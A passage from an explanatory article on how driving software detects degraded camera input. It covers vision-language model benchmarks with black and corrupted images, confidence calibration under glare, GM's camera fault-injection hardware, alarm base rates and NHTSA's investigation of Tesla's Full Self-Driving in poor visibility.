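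Manufacturers could replace the doubtful rates by injecting the same faults into their own software and publishing how often the car leaves its lane or crashes. DriveFI shows this is possible, since several of its researchers worked at NVIDIA and tested the company's own system.

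## Can the system tell that its own input is bad?

If a car's software detects that a camera has stopped producing usable images, it can slow the car, give other sensors more weight or hand control to the driver. Degradation detection recognises when sensor data have become too poor to rely on. Developers have to build it separately because a perception network produces an output for any input, including a completely black image.

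### Why a network answers anyway

A classifier turns its logits ℓ into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p(i) = e^(ℓᵢ) / (e^(ℓ₁) + e^(ℓ₂) + …)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for car, truck and bus give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so without a "can't tell" class, the network divides all of it among kinds of object.

All black images are the same input, so the network gives the same output for each of them, determined only by its weights and biases. That output may resemble the class frequencies in the training data, or it may be arbitrary, because the network was trained on clear images and never penalised for a bad answer to a black one.

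Noise can even raise the network's confidence. In the edge-filter example, camera noise increased the spread of the values passed to the next layer by 58%. If this increase carried through to the output and multiplied all three logits by 1.58, the probability for "car" would rise from 67% to 80%, although the noise adds no information about the object.

Object detectors usually output only the boxes whose confidence is above a threshold. If fog lowers every box's confidence below the threshold, the planner receives an empty list, the same output it would receive on an empty road in clear weather.

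### Driving models tested without images

Some developers want to use vision-language models in cars. These models answer written questions about images in words, so they could in principle report that they can't see. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them, all from 2024 or earlier, with a benchmark called DriveBench. Each model answered questions about driving scenes when given clean images, corrupted images (15 kinds of corruption) and entirely black images.

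The table shows the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about what another road user is doing. Each question has three options, so guessing would give about 33%.

| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion weights | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion weights | 60.0 | 23.5 |
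| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

GPT-4o did as well without a picture as with one. The questions name the camera that captured the object and give the object's position in the image, which is often enough for a decent guess. Most traffic also goes straight, and "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the source dataset's questions about the car's own next move. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers but left the clues in the wording. They also favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, which may include many that it could guess.

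The two lowest scores in the table might come from the safest behaviour, which is declining to answer when the image is too poor. The accuracy score counts "I can't see" as a wrong answer. Random guessing would score about 33%, so a score of 17.5% could mean that the model often declined to choose. Most models became more cautious when the question mentioned the corruption. They generally answered more often that the image was too poor to tell, and GPT-4o's accuracy on dark images fell by 13 points.

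Corrupting the images had little effect on most models' scores. On questions about other road users and about the car's own behaviour, it cut the human score by about a fifth and GPT-4o's by less than 3%. The drop in the human score shows that the corruption removed useful information, so GPT-4o's score more likely held up because it made little use of the images in the first place than because it was robust.

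Xie and colleagues also asked the models directly what was wrong with the image. GPT-4o correctly identified 57% of weather corruptions, 44% of sensor failures and only 29% of water splashes and lens obstructions. The larger LLaVA-1.5 model recognised 80% of the motion corruptions but still answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed. Recognising a fault is therefore of little use unless the developer makes the model's answer depend on it. These percentages are roughly detection rates, but they have no matching false-alarm rate, because the wording of the question implied that something was wrong.

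### Does confidence fall when the image gets worse?

A wrong answer does less harm if the system gives it low confidence, since the planner can then discount it. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested whether five newer models give their wrong answers low confidence, using glare, fog, motion blur and blurred patches that imitate a dirty lens.

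Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, evaluators group the model's answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the percentage of its answers that are right, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a group's average confidence is 90% and 60% of its answers are right, its gap is 30 percentage points.

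If a model is overconfident in every group, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding the published accuracy and calibration error therefore gives the average confidence, or an upper limit on it if the model isn't overconfident in every group. The table shows these sums for 1,117 questions about objects, numbers and directions in nuScenes scenes. All figures are percentages.

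| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, glare | Implied confidence, clean | Implied confidence, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 49.5 | 63.4 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 54.7 | 63.3 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 29.5 | 40.4 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 45.1 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 69.1 | 67.0 |

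In glare, Qwen3.5 gave almost a third fewer correct answers, but its confidence stayed above 90%. Of the four models, only Alpamayo, which NVIDIA developed for driving, showed a drop in implied confidence, which fell by 2 points while its accuracy fell by 5. A planner that ignored every answer below 80% confidence would get hardly any protection with either model, because most of Qwen3.5's wrong answers would pass and Alpamayo's confidence would be much the same in glare as in clear weather.

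The effect depends on what the questions require. On questions from French driving theory tests, no corruption lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. Many of these questions can probably be answered by knowing the traffic rules, so this result is no better evidence that the models saw the images clearly than GPT-4o's score with black images. The drop in the nuScenes test is in one way more encouraging, because glare can lower a model's accuracy only if the model is using the image.

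Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that enhances the parts of the image that the model attends to most. Under glare, the method raised Qwen3.5's accuracy on the nuScenes questions by 5.4 points and lowered LLaVA-OneVision's by 2.4, so a developer would have to test it on each model separately.

### What a checksum can confirm

Checksums can reveal altered weights because the developer has the correct weights to compare them with. An image cannot be checked for accuracy this way because there is no correct image of the scene to compare it with. A checksum on camera data confirms only that the data arrived as the camera sent them, so an image taken through a mud-covered lens would still pass.

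Faults between the camera and the computer are easier to catch, provided the diagnostics work. Rai (2026), in *How GM “breaks” camera streams on purpose to help build safer vehicles*, describes how the carmaker tests them. Real cameras can't produce a frozen frame or a cut-off line on request, so engineers used to wait for the fault to happen or interfere with the cables by hand. GM now replaces the camera with a programmable chip that plugs into the car's computer through the same connection. The chip sends a valid video stream and damages it on command. It can:

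- send wrong checksums or damaged headers;
- drop or shorten lines of the image;
- leave out the markers that end a line or frame;
- repeat a frozen frame;
- change pixel values.

A companion board simulates broken or short-circuited cables. The car's computer selects the fault during an automated test, and engineers can repeat it at the same frame.

Some of these faults are much harder to detect than others. Software can detect a wrong checksum by recalculating it. A frozen frame can pass every checksum, so the software has to watch a frame counter or compare successive images, which are never quite identical in a real camera because of noise. Changed pixels are harder still to detect, because GM's chip can calculate a new checksum to match the altered line. Then only software that examines the content of the picture has any chance of finding the fault.

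GM's setup sends generated test patterns instead of road scenes, so it can test the electronics and diagnostics but not how a perception network responds to fog. Rai reports better product quality and faster debugging, but doesn't say what share of the injected faults the diagnostics caught.

### Judging the picture itself

To detect mud, fog or glare, software has to examine the content of the data. The most direct way is to use an image-quality or blockage classifier. A simple version measures sharpness by comparing each pixel with its neighbours, since blur and fog make neighbouring pixels more alike. Another looks for patches that hardly change while the car is moving, because dirt on the lens stays in the same place in the image. Developers can also train a small network on images labelled "blocked", "glare" or "clear". Such a network may miss faults that its labels don't cover, and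 smooth surfaces such as an overcast sky or a tunnel wall can look like a blocked lens.

A car with several kinds of sensor can compare their readings. Suppose a camera measures the distance to the car ahead with a standard deviation of 3 metres and a radar with one of 0.5 metres. When both work, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of √(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.04 metres. An alarm that goes off when the readings differ by more than three times that value, 9.1 metres, would go off falsely in about 0.3% of measurements if the errors follow a bell curve. If fog made the camera overestimate the distance by 12 metres, the alarm would go off for about 83% of the wrong measurements.

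This comparison doesn't show which sensor is right, and it fails when both sensors miss the same object. A car with only cameras can't use it, a drawback that people seldom mention when they debate camera-only designs. Such a car can still compare cameras whose views overlap, but the same fog affects them all.

The perception network's own activations offer another signal. The developer records the usual mean and spread of many internal features on clean data, and the car then measures how far each new image departs from them. For k independent features f₁ to f_k with usual means μ and standard deviations σ, the distance is:

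D² = ((f₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((f_k − μ_k)/σ_k)²

With 100 features, D² averages 100 on clean images, with a standard deviation of about 14. If noise makes every feature vary 1.58 times as much as usual, as in the edge-filter example, D² rises to about 250, far above its usual range. Blur weakens the responses of edge filters and can push D² below that range, so the monitor needs a lower limit too. Real features are correlated, so the developer has to correct for this.

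Unusual activations can have harmless causes, such as a clear view of an unfamiliar city that differs from the training data. They can also come from damaged weights, as with the flipped bits that range checks catch. An activation monitor can therefore detect both sensor and weight faults, but its alarm alone doesn't show whether to clean the lens or reload the weights.

Finally, a system can estimate its own uncertainty. One common method trains several networks from different random starting points and treats disagreement between them as a warning. This works if the networks give different answers when the image is poor. If they all default to the most common answer, such as "going ahead", they agree and the method gives no warning.

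Mammen and colleagues tested an uncertainty score that combines how undecided the model is with how much the relevant parts of the image contributed to its answer. They report the score's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than chance. On the nuScenes questions, the score became less useful in glare, when it was most needed. Qwen3.5's AUROC fell from 67.0% on clean images to 60.0% in glare, and LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 64.7% to 52.1%. Alpamayo's rose from 51.7% on clean images to 60.5% with lens patches.

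An uncertainty score with an AUROC of 60% separates wrong answers from right ones poorly. If the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of the wrong answers also flags 82% of the right ones. With an AUROC of 67%, it would still flag 75% of the right answers.

### How many alarms are real?

Even a far better detector can give mostly false alarms, as with map changes, because most driving takes place with usable images. Let π be the share of time in which the input is degraded, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right is:

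πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the input is degraded 1% of the time, and the detector catches 90% of those cases and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. In 10,000 minutes of driving, 100 minutes are degraded and 90 of them trigger an alarm. The other 9,900 minutes produce 198 false alarms. Only 90 of the 288 alarms, or about 31%, are correct, and ten degraded minutes pass without warning.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would make 82% of the alarms correct. On a foggy morning, when the input might be degraded for 20% of the driving, 92% of the alarms would be correct even at the original false-alarm rate. A single percentage for a detector's reliability therefore means little without the conditions of the measurement.

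Designers can reduce false alarms by having the system wait until several frames in a row look bad. If the errors were independent, a 2% false-alarm rate per frame would fall to 8 in a million for three consecutive frames. But a low sun on wet asphalt that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next, so the system has to wait longer. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 60 metres during a two-second wait. Lowering the threshold allows earlier warnings but annoys the driver with more false alarms, and a driver who has had two false alarms for every real one may stop taking them seriously.

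### Tesla's degradation detector

The fullest public account of such a system in ordinary cars comes from an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to supervise.

In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024 and began work on an improved detector the next day.

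NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes with one death, and the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, a required step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

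NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions where the warning was missing or late. In each of these further crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. One would expect this if the same glare defeats both the perception network and the function meant to monitor it.

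Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the improved detector might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been equipped with it. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

We can't tell from nine crashes how often the detector fails. Even if it caught 90% of dangerous situations in time, most crash reports would still involve late warnings, because most drives with timely warnings would end without a crash and never reach the regulator. The true number of crashes may also be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

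### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

The regulator has asked Tesla for the missing rates. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, names two versions of the detector, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, Tesla must supply the counts of true and false alarms and of correct and missed detections, the threshold, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. NHTSA also wants to know how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how much later it alerts the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise at all.

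According to the letter, Tesla made the alert less noticeable in a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. Frequent false alarms may have been the motive, but NHTSA is still asking for the reason. Without the chime, drivers will notice the message only if they look at the screen. NHTSA separately asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases.

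Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system in the nine crashes. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the title alone is not enough to infer much more.

Tesla says publicly that better camera processing solves the problem. In its letter, NHTSA cites an April 2025 earnings call in which the company said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA also asks Tesla to justify statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

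Photon-counting could well help if it means that the network reads the sensor's raw values before the camera software compresses them into an ordinary picture. Raw data can preserve differences between very bright areas that the finished picture shows as uniform white. But it can't remove the noise that glare adds. Suppose a dark car sends 100 photons to a pixel and the road behind it sends 120. Photon counts fluctuate at random by about the square root of their average, here roughly 10, so the difference of 20 is twice the noise. If sunlight scattered by the windscreen adds 10,000 photons to both, the noise rises to about 100, five times the difference.

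Averaging over 100 pixels would restore the original ratio but lose fine detail, and a distant car may not cover 100 pixels. Averaging also can't recover differences in brightness that were lost when pixels reached their maximum value. The claim, as NHTSA reports it, covers only glare, but some of the crashes happened in fog or dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

Outsiders can check little of this for now. When NHTSA upgraded the case, Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the agency's case page, nearly all of which were either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the 24 answers to 23 September, including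 those on photon-counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the driver alerts. The counts of correct and false alarms were still due in August. The investigation was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).
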